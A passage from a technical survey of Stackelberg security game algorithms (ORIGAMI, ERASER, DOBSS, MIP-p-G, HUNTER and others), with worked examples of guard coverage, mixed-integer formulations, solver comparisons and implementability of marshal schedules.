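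Simpler plans do worse against the same attacker:

| Plan | Coverage | Target he attacks | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| Guard always at target 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | −8 |
| Guard always at target 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| Equal odds | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | −2.67 |
| Zero-sum plan | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1 | −2.67 |
| Optimal commitment | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 1 | −1.5 |

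A guard who always stands at target 1 is worse than no guard, because the attacker moves to the target where he does the most damage. The zero-sum plan assumes that the attacker wants to hurt the defender as much as possible, so it makes her expected loss equal at targets 1 and 2. The guard therefore spends two thirds of the time at target 2, where a successful attack would hurt her most. But this attacker cares more about target 1, and the plan does no better against him than sending the guard to a random target.

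The separate LPs can also be merged into one, as with an ordinary payoff table. Casorrán and colleagues do this with a variable for each pair of targets, the joint probability that one is covered and the other attacked. They prove that with one attacker type, dropping the whole-number requirement does not change the optimum.

### Lowering the attacker's payoff with ORIGAMI

Kiekintveld and colleagues also gave an even faster method, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), which needs no LP solver. It applies to games with one attacker type and interchangeable guards who each cover one target. It also assumes that covering a target makes an attack there strictly better for the defender (Dc(j) > Du(j)) and strictly worse for the attacker (Ac(j) < Au(j)).

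ORIGAMI pushes the attacker's best payoff down as far as the guards allow. To bring his payoff from target j down to a level x, the defender needs this much coverage:

> c(j) = (Au(j) − x) / (Au(j) − Ac(j))

Targets that are worth less than x to the attacker even when unguarded need no coverage. The targets that give him exactly x form the attack set.

In the three-target game, the level starts at 10, with only target 1 in the attack set. Lowering it to 6 takes coverage of 0.4 on target 1, and target 2 then joins the set. To lower the level further, the defender must add coverage to both targets, and each unit takes 1/10 of a guard at target 1 and 1/6 at target 2. She has 0.6 of a guard left, enough for 0.6 / (1/10 + 1/6) = 2.25 units, so the level falls to 3.75.

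| Level | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0 | 1.467 |

Target 3 would join the attack set only at level 2, which a single guard can't reach. The coverage at level 3.75 matches the LP solution.

The level may also stop falling before the guards run out. Suppose the defender has two guards, and the attacker gets 5 from target 1 even if it is covered, perhaps because a failed attack there still brings publicity. His best payoff can't go below 5, however many guards she has. At that level she needs coverage of 1 on target 1 and 1/6 on target 2, and ORIGAMI doesn't use the rest of her second guard's time. Extra coverage on target 2 would only remove it from the attack set, which can't improve her payoff.

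The published pseudocode doesn't match this description. Its stopping test appears to have sign errors, and a program that followed it literally would leave the main loop on the first pass. Correcting the signs isn't enough, because if any coverage would reach 1 before the next target joins the set, the code jumps to the level where that happens, even if the guards run out first. With only one guard in the publicity example, it would return coverage of 1 and 1/6, which needs more than one guard. A safer rule is to find the level at which the guards run out and use the larger of that level and the highest Ac(j) in the formula. With one guard, this gives a level of about 5.45 and coverage of about 0.91 and 0.09.

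### Why the defender's payoffs drop out

ORIGAMI maximises the defender's payoff without using her payoff values. This works because x is the lowest payoff she can hold the attacker to. Under any other plan, he attacks some target t that gives him at least x. Target t must therefore be worth at least x to him when uncovered, so it is also in ORIGAMI's attack set. Since he gets at least x from t under the other plan, its coverage there can't be higher than under ORIGAMI. By the payoff assumption, the defender would be at least as well off if he attacked t under ORIGAMI's plan. Under the tie-breaking rule, he chooses the target in the attack set that is best for her, so her payoff is at least that high.

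The optimal coverage would therefore be the same if the defender lost 800 instead of 8 from an attack on target 2. ORIGAMI in effect solves a zero-sum game by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. The zero-sum plan in the earlier table came from a game that kept the defender's payoffs and replaced the attacker's instead.

This argument fails if a guard can make an attack worse for the defender. Suppose her payoff is −5 from a gunfight at target 1 and −4 from an unopposed attack there. With ORIGAMI's coverage, an attack on target 1 gives her −4.625. ERASER, which doesn't need the payoff assumptions, would leave target 1 unguarded and give her −4.

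### Faster ways to find the level

Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011) analysed the method further in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*. If covered targets give the attacker 0 and no target needs a permanent guard, the level for an attack set of k targets is (k − m) divided by the sum of 1/Au(j) over those targets. In the three-target game, k = 2 gives 1 / (1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75. Trying k = 3 gives about 2.61, which is more than target 3 is worth to the attacker, so target 3 is not in the attack set.

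ORIGAMI's running time grows with the square of the number of targets, n. Lerma and colleagues use a halving search to find the right attack set in time proportional to n in this special case, and n log n in general. Searching for the level itself is even simpler. At level 4, the three-target game needs 0.93 guards, so the level can go lower. At 3.5 it needs 1.07, which is too many, so the level lies between 3.5 and 4. Each further test halves this interval, and about 50 passes through the list of targets determine the level to roughly 15 digits.

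Kiekintveld and colleagues also wrote the method as a mixed-integer program, ORIGAMI-MILP. It minimises the attacker's best payoff a and has a 0/1 variable g(j) for each target, which is 1 if the target is in the attack set. The main constraints are:

> A(c, j) ≤ a ≤ A(c, j) + (1 − g(j)) M for every target j
>
> c(j) ≤ g(j) for every target j
>
> Σ c(j) ≤ m

The first line makes a equal to the attacker's highest payoff and requires every target in the attack set to give him exactly that payoff. The second allows coverage only inside the set, so the defender can't use surplus guards to remove a target from it. For the three-target game, the solution has g = (1, 1, 0) and a = 3.75. The 0/1 variables aren't necessary, because an LP that minimises a subject to A(c, j) ≤ a and the limits on coverage finds the same value of a. ORIGAMI's formula then gives the coverage.

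*Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that ASPEN, a solver for games in which guards have restricted schedules, uses ORIGAMI to compute bounds and decide how to branch.

### Turning coverage into guard assignments

Coverage probabilities don't specify where each guard should go. Suppose two guards should cover four targets with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If each guard independently picked a target with half these probabilities (0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1), they would often choose the same one. The first target would then have a guard only about 70% of the time instead of 90%.

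In 2009, Kiekintveld and colleagues found the lottery by solving a linear program with a variable for every possible assignment, which brings back the combinatorial growth that ERASER avoids. A much simpler method is comb sampling, which Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Urban Security*, a study of randomised policing on city road networks. The defender lays the probabilities end to end along a line. Here target 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.9, target 2 from 0.9 to 1.5, target 3 from 1.5 to 1.8 and target 4 from 1.8 to 2. She then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sends the two guards to the targets whose stretches contain u and u + 1.

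| Random number u | Targets covered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 |

Target 2, for example, gets a guard with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, as required. With m guards, the defender uses the points u, u + 1, ..., u + m − 1. The probability that one of these points lands in a target's stretch equals the length of that stretch. No stretch is longer than 1 and the points are exactly 1 apart, so two guards never go to the same target. If the coverage adds up to less than m, the end of the line is empty, and a guard whose point falls there is not assigned to a target.

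The assignment changes only where a stretch ends or a new unit begins, so the lottery uses at most n + 1 assignments. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) uses Carathéodory's theorem, a general result about weighted averages of points, to derive the same bound for more complicated kinds of assignment.

Such a short list of assignments can be a weakness. In the example, whenever target 3 has a guard, the other guard is at target 1, so an attacker who sees a guard at target 3 knows where the other one is. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the defender shuffle the targets before each draw. The order 1, 4, 2, 3 would make targets 3 and 4 a possible pair. Every order gives the same coverage, so shuffling does not change coverage, but it lets the lottery use far more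 combinations.

They also show how much the choice of lottery can matter when the attacker sees part of the guard assignment. In their zero-sum example, two guards cover four targets with probabilities 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the defender's expected payoff is 0 if the attacker can't see any guards. Suppose he can see whether target 1 has a guard. If she always covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, her expected payoff falls to −4/3. A lottery over all six pairs with the same coverage probabilities gives her −8/9. Her best plan gives her −1/3, but it changes the coverage probabilities so that target 1 is always guarded. Coverage probabilities therefore fully describe her strategy only if the attacker learns nothing about that day's assignment.

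Comb sampling also requires that any guard can cover any target. Suppose instead that a dog team can cover only targets 1 and 2, and a patrol only targets 2 and 3. The LPs of Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr handle this case with a separate probability for each guard and target. One possible solution is:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog team | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Patrol | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

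If the dogs and the patrol were assigned independently, both would go to target 2 a fifth of the time, so its coverage would be 0.7 instead of 0.9. A joint lottery avoids this. With probability 0.5 the dogs go to target 1 and the patrol to target 2, with probability 0.1 they go to targets 1 and 3, and with probability 0.4 they go to targets 2 and 3. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists whenever no row or column of the table adds up to more than 1, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. There is no such guarantee when one guard can cover several targets at once, so ERASER-C, which extends ERASER to that case, can return coverage that no lottery achieves.

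### The timings of 2009

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested their methods on a computer with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory, and solved the mixed-integer programs with CPLEX 9.0. All the games had one attacker type, and the random games' payoffs satisfied ORIGAMI's assumptions.

| Method | Largest random game reported | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 20 targets, 5 guards | 4.68 minutes |
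| ERASER | 3,000 targets, 25 guards | 13.3 minutes |
| ORIGAMI | 1,000,000 targets, 10,000 guards | 1.51 hours |

ERASER took 0.002 seconds on the games with 20 targets. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger games, because five guards can already cover 20 targets in 15,504 ways, which gives the program more than 300,000 z variables. A game with 3,000 targets and 25 guards has more than 10⁶⁰ assignments. ORIGAMI solved games of that size in seconds. Its time for a million targets comes from a single run.

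The gain was much smaller when the payoff table was already small. On the data from Los Angeles airport, with 784 assignments, DOBSS took 0.94 seconds and ERASER took 0.23.

These times are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show how well ERASER handles uncertainty about the attacker. With one attacker type, its 0/1 variables have only one valid setting per target, so branch and bound considers at most 3,000 choices even in the largest of these games. With several types, the number of choices grows exponentially, as in DOBSS.

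## What makes a mixed-integer formulation fast or slow

Two mixed-integer programs for the same game can have the same optimal solution, yet one may take seconds to solve and the other hours. Much of the difference comes from how tight their LP relaxations are, meaning how close the relaxation's value is to the true optimum. With a tight relaxation, branch and bound can discard a branch after fixing the responses of only a few attacker types. With a loose one, it must fix many more, and each extra type multiplies the number of branches. But a tighter program usually has more variables or constraints, so each of its LPs takes longer to solve.

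### How M loosens the bound

In the 2x2 game with one follower, the leader's best commitment gives her 3.5. The DOBSS relaxation can give a higher value because it lets the follower choose a column fractionally. If the leader always plays U, the follower gets 1 from L and nothing from R, so he would play L. The big-M constraint for R becomes 1 ≤ (1 − q(R))M, which rules out q(R) = 1 but allows a fraction when M > 1. With M = 10, q(R) can be 0.9, and the objective is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. With M = 1,000, q(R) can be 0.999, and the objective rises to 3.998. The relaxation gives exactly 3.5 with M = 1, the smallest safe value, and stays exact up to M = 4.

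The smallest safe M can differ from one constraint to the next. For column j of a given type, Casorrán and colleagues subtract the type's payoff from column j in each row from his highest payoff in that row, and set M to the largest difference. In the two-type game where type 1 has probability 0.7, M can be 1 in three of the four constraints and must be 3 only for type 2's column R. Using 3 everywhere gives a relaxation value of about 3.53, while the separate values give 3.30, which is closer to the optimum of 2.9.

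For security games, they set the attacker's M for target j to his highest payoff from any target minus his lowest payoff from j. This can be larger than necessary, because the constraint for j needs slack only when he attacks a different target. In the earlier game with one guard and three targets, their rule gives M = 10 for target 1, but 6 is enough.

### Three programs for general games

Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2019), in *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, ranked the known programs by the tightness of their relaxations. The smallest is D2, which has no z variables. Like ERASER, it has a variable d(θ) for the leader's payoff against each type and a second set of big-M constraints:

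> d(θ) ≤ Σ x(i) R(θ, i, j) + (1 − q(θ, j)) M for every type θ and column j

The largest is MIP-p-G, where p stands for the number of follower types. It keeps the z variables of DOBSS but replaces the big-M constraints with these:

> Σ z(θ, i, j) [C(θ, i, j) − C(θ, i, k)] ≥ 0 for every type θ and every pair of columns j and k, summing over rows i

This constraint follows from the requirement that column k's payoff exceed column j's by at most (1 − q(θ, j))M. Multiplying both sides by q(θ, j) eliminates M, because q(θ, j) is 0 or 1 and the right-hand side is therefore zero. On the left, each product x(i) q(θ, j) becomes z(θ, i, j). The result is the best-response constraint of the merged LP, with one copy for each type.

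With one follower, the three relaxations of the 2x2 game have these values:

| | Smallest safe M | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 3.5 | 8 | 503 |
| DOBSS | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.998 |
| MIP-p-G | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A large M weakens D2 the most. When the follower splits his choice about evenly, both constraints on d have slack of about M/2, and the bound grows without limit as M grows. Yin and Tambe (2012) make this criticism of DOBSS in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, but it applies to D2 instead. In the published version of DOBSS, each type's z variables form a probability distribution, so the bound can't exceed the leader's largest payoff, though it can still be too loose to be useful.

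Casorrán and colleagues proved that, with their values of M, the MIP-p-G relaxation is at least as tight as that of DOBSS, which is at least as tight as that of D2. They also gave examples in which the relaxations differ. In one, the leader gets 1 from one cell of a 2x2 table and 0 from the others. In that cell's row the follower strictly prefers the other column, and in the other row he gets 0 either way. The leader can't get more than 0, and the MIP-p-G relaxation gives 0. The DOBSS relaxation gives 0.5 even with the smallest safe M, because it allows each row and each column to have probability 0.5 and the valuable cell to have probability 0.5 as well.

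### What remains when M is gone

With several types, even the MIP-p-G relaxation can be loose. In the two-type game, it gives 3.30 instead of 2.9. The leader's payoff from each type depends on p, the probability that she plays D. Type 1 switches from L to R at p = 1/2, where her payoff from him jumps from 1.5 to 3.5. The relaxation replaces this broken line with the lowest concave curve on or above it, which rises steadily from 2 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 1/2. With one type, the relaxation is still tight because the highest point of the curve is also on the original line.

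With two types, the relaxation adds their curves. The sum may be highest at a value of p where one curve lies above the true payoff. Each cell below gives the true payoff, then the relaxed one.

| p | From type 1 | From type 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2.6, 2.6 |
| 1/4 | 1.75, 2.75 | 3.75, 3.75 | 2.35, 3.05 |
| 1/2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 2.83 | 2.9, 3.3 |
| 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2.4, 2.4 |

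The gap at p = 1/2 comes entirely from type 2. He should play L there, but the relaxation splits the even mix into two parts. One part has weight 2/3 and puts probability 1/4 on D, which makes him willing to play R. The other has weight 1/3 and puts probability 1 on D, and he responds to it with L.

The leader could achieve this outcome if she could send type 2 a private signal. She would toss a fair coin to choose her row and tell type 1 nothing. She would recommend R to type 2 whenever the coin gave U and a third of the time when it gave D, and L otherwise. After hearing "R", type 2 would believe that she was playing D with probability 1/4, so he would be willing to follow the recommendation. Her expected payoff would be 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 2.83 = 3.30.

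The two values match because the LP that Xu and colleagues use to find the best combination of lottery and signals has the same objective and constraints as the MIP-p-G relaxation, with q(θ, j) as the probability of recommending column j to type θ. The relaxation's value is therefore always what the leader could get with a separate signal for each type, assuming that each type hears only his own signal. If type 1 could overhear type 2's, he would play L after "R" and R after "L", and the leader's payoff would fall to about 2.37, less than she can get without signals. Xu and colleagues also show how to add constraints that make each type prefer his own signal.

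### The versions for security games

The three programs have compact counterparts for games in which each guard covers one target. D2 becomes ERASER, DOBSS becomes SDOBSS and MIP-p-G becomes MIP-p-S. The last two have a variable y(θ, k, j) for the joint probability that target k has a guard and type θ attacks target j. The best-response constraint in MIP-p-S, which again contains no M, is:

> Ac(θ, j) y(θ, j, j) + Au(θ, j) [q(θ, j) − y(θ, j, j)] ≥ Ac(θ, k) y(θ, k, j) + Au(θ, k) [q(θ, j) − y(θ, k, j)]

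For every type and every pair of targets j and k, one constraint requires that an attacker who hits j expect at least as much from j as from k. Further constraints keep each y(θ, k, j) between 0 and q(θ, j), limit the sum of y(θ, k, j) over k to m times q(θ, j), and give every type the same total coverage of each target.

In the three-target game, the defender's optimum is −1.5, but the relaxations of ERASER and SDOBSS both give 0, as if she could prevent every loss. Both allow the attack to be split evenly between targets 1 and 2, with half of a guard at each. In SDOBSS, this means that the guard is always at the target under attack. MIP-p-S rules this out, because an attacker who knew that the guard was at target 1 would choose target 2. Its relaxation gives the exact optimum whenever there is only one attacker type, so here it gives −1.5.

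The order of tightness is the same as for the general programs, but MIP-p-S is much larger than ERASER. With 70 targets and 12 attacker types, ERASER has 934 variables and MIP-p-S has almost 60,000.

### When the larger program wins

Casorrán and colleagues tested the general programs on 270 random games with 10 to 30 actions per player and two to six types, using the commercial solver Gurobi 6.5.1 with a three-hour limit. In half of the games, all payoffs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. In the other half, about a tenth of the payoffs could be as high as 100. They tested the security programs on games with up to 70 targets and 12 types, where the defender had enough guards for 25%, 50% or 75% of the targets. These games also came in two versions, one with evenly spread payoffs and one with some much larger ones.

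The gap is the percentage by which the relaxation's value exceeds the optimum. In the two-type game, the gap for MIP-p-G is about 14%.

| Program | Mean gap, evenly spread payoffs | Mean gap, some large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | 118% | 103% |
| DOBSS | 23% | 41% |
| MIP-p-G | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| ERASER | 241% | 168% |
| SDOBSS | 39% | 19% |
| MIP-p-S | 3.1% | 0.35% |

MIP-p-G and MIP-p-S also needed the fewest search nodes, but they were not always the fastest. On the general games with evenly spread payoffs, DOBSS and MIP-p-G were about equally fast, because MIP-p-G's LPs took longest to solve. When some payoffs were large, MIP-p-G was the fastest and DOBSS was a close second. D2 did well on medium-sized games but fell behind on the hardest ones.

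In security games with evenly spread payoffs, the smallest program, ERASER, was the fastest on about 80% of the games with up to 50 targets and eight types, despite its very loose bounds. Its LPs are so small that it can solve many more of them in the same time. The ranking changed when Casorrán and colleagues ran larger games of the same kind, with 30 to 70 targets, six to 12 types and a 30-minute limit. MIP-p-S solved 95% of these, SDOBSS 56% and ERASER 45%.

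They also tried tightening D2 and DOBSS by eliminating the variables a(θ) and comparing every pair of columns directly. These versions searched slightly fewer nodes, but the extra constraints slowed each LP so much that total time increased.

### Bounds for dozens or hundreds of types

HBGS, which solves smaller games to prune combinations of responses, gets its bounds without relaxing any integer variables. In the two-type game, its single-type bounds cap the leader's payoff at 3.65, while the MIP-p-G relaxation caps it at 3.30. The relaxation's bound is never looser than one based on single types, because the relaxation uses the same leader lottery against all types, while single-type bounds allow a different lottery against each.

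HBGS makes up for this when it merges types, because its bounds for a pair of types fully account for the conflict between them, while the relaxation accounts for it only partly. Merging requires extra work on the smaller games, which took about 40% of the best HBGS version's time in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

Yin and Tambe's algorithm, HUNTER (Handling UNcerTainty Efficiently using Relaxation), computes an LP bound at every node of its search. They derived this LP differently from MIP-p-G's relaxation, but the two give the same bound. HUNTER also tests each LP solution against the types' true responses, which often produces a good commitment early.

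In the two-type game, the first LP has a value of 3.30 at p = 1/2. The true payoff there is 2.9, so the optimum lies between 2.9 and 3.30. HUNTER then branches on the type whose choice is most evenly split in the LP solution. This is type 2, who plays L with weight 1/3 and R with weight 2/3.

| Fixed responses | LP value | What HUNTER does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | Branches on type 2 |
| Type 2 plays L | 2.9 | Discards the branch, because it can't beat 2.9 |
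| Type 2 plays R | 3.05 | Branches on type 1 |
| Type 2 plays R, type 1 plays L | 2.6 | Discards the branch |
| Type 2 plays R, type 1 plays R | – | Discards the branch as infeasible |

HUNTER solves five LPs here, one more than trying all four pairs of responses. The bounds pay off only when there are many types. On random games with five actions per player, Yin and Tambe reported these averages for HUNTER:

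| Types | Seconds | Nodes searched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 21 |
| 50 | 17.7 | 316 |
| 100 | 178 | 1,596 |
| 150 | 405 | 2,628 |
| 200 | 1,144 | 5,328 |

With 200 types there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ combinations of responses. Neither HBGS nor DOBSS could solve the games with 50 types within an hour. A defender who is unsure about one attacker's payoffs might need this many types, because she can draw random samples of those payoffs and treat each as a type.

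HUNTER keeps its LPs small with Benders decomposition, which adds constraints only when they are needed. A master LP chooses the leader's strategy and estimates her payoff from each type. A separate LP for each type then checks the estimate and, if it is too high, returns an inequality that rules it out. In the two-type game, one such inequality is d(2) ≤ (14 − 11p)/3, the falling part of type 2's relaxed payoff curve. Each branch can reuse its parent's inequalities because it only restricts the leader further. With 50 types, reusing inequalities and choosing the branching type carefully reduced the average time from 51.5 to 14 seconds.

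The comparison between HBGS and DOBSS also depends on the solver. Yin and Tambe ran both with CPLEX 12 and got different runtimes from those published in 2011. They attributed the difference to the earlier tests having used GLPK, a free solver. The large advantage of HBGS over DOBSS in 2011 may therefore not hold with a stronger solver.

### Which security games are hardest

The number of guards also affects how long a game takes to solve. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, divided the number of available guards by the number beyond which more guards no longer help the defender. If each guard covers one target, this is the number of guards divided by the number of targets. They tested eight algorithms on 100 random games per setting, and running times always peaked at the feasible ratio closest to 0.5. With 15 targets and two attacker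 types, the multiple-LP method, DOBSS and HBGS were all slowest with eight guards. ERASER was slowest with 37 guards for 75 targets, and its running time peaked near a ratio of 0.5 whether it used GLPK or any of four LP methods in CPLEX.

For programs that list every guard assignment, the number of possible assignments explains the result. There are 105 ways to assign two guards to 15 targets and 6,435 ways to assign eight, the most for any number of guards. The result for ERASER is more informative because ERASER's size doesn't depend on the number of guards.

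The evidence is weaker for guards who can each cover two targets. In those tests, Jain and colleagues found the peak at 20 guards and counted 40 as enough to saturate 100 targets. But the paper's definition of saturation requires covering every target, which takes at least 50 such guards, so this peak is at a ratio of 0.4 or less.

They also connect the peak to a phase transition, a sudden change in the share of games where the defender can reach a given payoff. The share rises steeply around a ratio of 0.5, and more steeply with more targets. But they set the required payoff to the median optimum at that ratio, so half of the games had to reach it there. A different required payoff would move the transition, so the transition doesn't explain why games near 0.5 are the hardest.

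Tests with few guards can make an algorithm look faster than it would be on harder games. ERASER's largest test in 2009 had 25 guards for 3,000 targets, a guard-to-target ratio below 0.01. Jain and colleagues put the ratios in the 2011 tests of HBGS at only 0.10 to 0.20. Casorrán and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it included games with a ratio of 0.5.

Optimisation may also help the defender most near this ratio. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, the optimal plan beat a simple rule by 5.07 at a ratio of 0.5, but by only 0.21 with a guard for every target. The rule picks the targets the attacker values most, twice as many as there are guards, and spreads the guards evenly over them. At a ratio of 0.5 it therefore covers all 50 targets equally, regardless of their values, so a better rule might have come closer to the optimum.

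### Tightening D2 without the extra variables

More recent work has returned to D2, because its small size makes it suitable for column generation, which adds guard assignments to the program only as they become useful. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, replace D2's big-M constraint on the leader's payoff with a tighter one:

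> d(θ) ≤ Σ x(i) R(θ, i, j) + Σ q(θ, k) G(θ, j, k), where the second sum runs over all columns k other than j

Here G(θ, j, k) is the most the leader can gain in any row if type θ plays k instead of j. The old constraint applied the largest possible gain to all the probability outside column j, while the new one uses a separate gain for each column. The same change tightens the follower's constraint. Casorrán and colleagues had already derived the leader's inequality in 2016, in their proof that DOBSS is at least as tight as D2, but D2 can use it without the z variables.

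The 2024 tests used a game in which targets cost different amounts to protect and the defender has a fixed budget. The tightened program solved 98% of the games within an hour, compared with about 90% for D2. On games solved within the limit, it took 18.7% of D2's time and generated about half as many columns. The leader's inequality helped more than the follower's. The tests compared versions of D2 and did not include MIP-p-G, which Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues considered harder to combine with column generation.

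DOBSS is also still in use. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) combines it with a learning algorithm for a defender who faces an unknown sequence of attackers.

### Choosing a program

With one attacker type, the per-action method, the merged LP or ORIGAMI is enough. With several types and a payoff table that fits in memory, MIP-p-G is a good first choice because it has no M to set and its first relaxation gives an upper bound on the defender's expected utility from any commitment. If its LPs take too long to solve, DOBSS is a reasonable alternative, provided that each constraint uses the smallest M that is safe for it.

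If each guard covers one target, ERASER is a sensible first choice because it is simple to write and solves most easy games quickly. If it hasn't finished after a few minutes and the gap between its best solution and its bound is still large, MIP-p-S is likely to do better. For dozens or hundreds of types with few actions each, HUNTER has the best published results, but it takes more programming than a single MILP. If there are too many guard assignments to list and coverage probabilities alone are not enough, the tightened version of D2 is the most practical starting point.

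These rankings come from random games and old solver versions, so a user with a large problem should time at least two programs on realistic payoffs. The tests should include games with about half the guards needed to cover every target, even if the real defender has fewer, because she may get more later.

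## Restricted schedules and coverage that cannot be carried out

An air marshal who flies to Europe usually flies back as well, so one assignment protects two flights. A schedule is a set of targets that one guard can cover in one assignment. When schedules contain more than one target, a program over coverage probabilities can return values that are not implementable, meaning that no lottery over guard assignments produces them. A defender who does not check for this may believe that a flight always has a marshal when it has none one day in four.

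### ERASER-C

Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to schedules in 2009. Their program, ERASER-C (the C stands for "constrained"), also allows several kinds of guard, each with its own list of schedules. The variable h(w, s) is the probability that a guard of kind w works schedule s, and R(w) is the number of guards of that kind. The main new constraints are:

> c(j) = Σ h(w, s) for every target j, summing over all kinds w and all schedules s that contain j
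>
> Σ h(w, s) ≤ R(w) for every kind w, summing over the schedules open to that kind
>
> 0 ≤ c(j) ≤ 1 for every target j

The constraints on the attacker's choice and the defender's payoff are the same as in ERASER.

The problem comes from the first line, which adds up the guards' probabilities of being at target j. This sum is the average number of guards there. If two guards are ever there together, it is greater than the probability that the target has at least one guard.

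As a result, ERASER-C can forbid coverage that the guards could carry out, or allow coverage that they could not. Suppose the only schedules are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Two guards who work one each cover all three targets, but ERASER-C forbids this because c(2) would be 2. The defender can avoid this problem by adding every subset of a schedule as its own schedule, so that the program can record the second guard as covering only target 3. Korzhyk and colleagues assume such partial schedules throughout their 2010 analysis. Even with partial schedules, the program can still allow coverage that the guards cannot carry out.

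### Four flights and two marshals

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this error with four targets and two different guards. In terms of flights, let A and B be outbound and C and D be return flights. One marshal can fly A and C or B and D. The other can fly A and D or B and C. If each of the four schedules has probability 0.5, every flight appears in two of them, so the program reports that all four flights always have a marshal. But whichever schedules the marshals work, they share a flight and leave another one empty:

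| First marshal | Second marshal | Flight without a marshal |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A and D | B |
| A and C | B and C | D |
| B and D | A and D | C |
| B and D | B and C | A |

If each marshal tosses a fair coin, every flight has a marshal only 75% of the time.

Because of this error, ERASER-C's solution also does not show which lottery is best. The solution is the same whatever the flights are worth. Suppose the game is zero-sum and the defender loses 3 if flight A is attacked while unguarded, 1 if any other unguarded flight is attacked, and nothing if the attacked flight is guarded. ERASER-C computes a loss of 0. With the two coins, the attacker chooses A and the defender's expected loss is 0.75. She could reduce it to 0.3 by using the last row of the table with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.3.

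Kiekintveld and colleagues knew that ERASER-C could return coverage that cannot be carried out. They warned in particular about odd cycles in the graph that has targets as points and pairs as lines. The four flights form an even cycle, so avoiding odd cycles is not enough when the guards differ. On realistic air marshal data, however, simple heuristics produced assignments close to the desired coverage.

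### Why single targets cause no trouble

If each guard covers one target, the defender can randomize without ever sending two guards to the same target, even if the guards have different lists of targets. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the table of probabilities that each guard covers each target is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones, each with at most one 1 in any row or column. Each of those tables assigns guards to targets, and its weight is the probability that the defender uses that assignment.

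The defender can find the lottery by removing one assignment at a time. For the earlier dog team (0.6 at target 1, 0.4 at target 2) and patrol (0.5 at each of targets 2 and 3), the steps are:

| Step | Dog team | Patrol | Probability | Left for the dog team | Left for the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target 1 | Target 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 at 1, 0.4 at 2 | 0.5 at 3 |
| 2 | Target 1 | Target 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 at 2 | 0.4 at 3 |
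| 3 | Target 2 | Target 3 | 0.4 | – | – |

At each step, the defender must leave enough probability in the lottery to give every target its required coverage. Target 2 needs coverage of 0.9, so the assignment that sends the dogs to target 1 and the patrol to target 3 can have a probability of at most 0.1. The theorem guarantees that a suitable choice always exists. With m guards and n targets, the lottery needs at most on the order of (m + n)² assignments, and a known algorithm finds them in time that grows like (m + n)^4.5. Together with one small LP per target, this algorithm gives an optimal commitment in polynomial time.

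*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives a more general condition, based on work by Budish and colleagues on random allocation. Each limit in the program restricts a set of variables. If the limits can be divided into two groups so that any two sets in the same group are either nested or disjoint, then all the coverage that the program allows is implementable. With single targets, the limits on guards form one group and the limits on targets form the other.

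The four-flight example fails this test. The limit on the first marshal restricts the schedules AC and BD, the limit on flight A restricts AC and AD, and the limit on flight C restricts AC and BC. Any two of these lists share AC, but neither contains the other, so the three limits would need three groups. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test does not prove that coverage is unimplementable.

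### Pairs of targets

The flight problem becomes easy again when the marshals are identical. The defender can write the probabilities of the pairs in a table with outbound flights as rows and return flights as columns. Korzhyk uses a slightly stronger form of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem in his dissertation to show that this table can be split into assignments that never use more marshals than are available. He adds rows and columns for marshals who cover only one flight.

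This construction requires a bipartite graph, meaning that the targets divide into two groups and every pair a guard can cover has one target from each group. Without that structure, the program can report coverage that cannot be carried out, even when the guards are identical. Suppose six targets form the corners of two separate triangles, and each of three guards can cover the two ends of any side. If each of the six sides has probability 0.5, the program reports full coverage. But one guard can cover only two corners of a triangle, and covering all three takes two guards, so three guards can cover at most five of the six targets.

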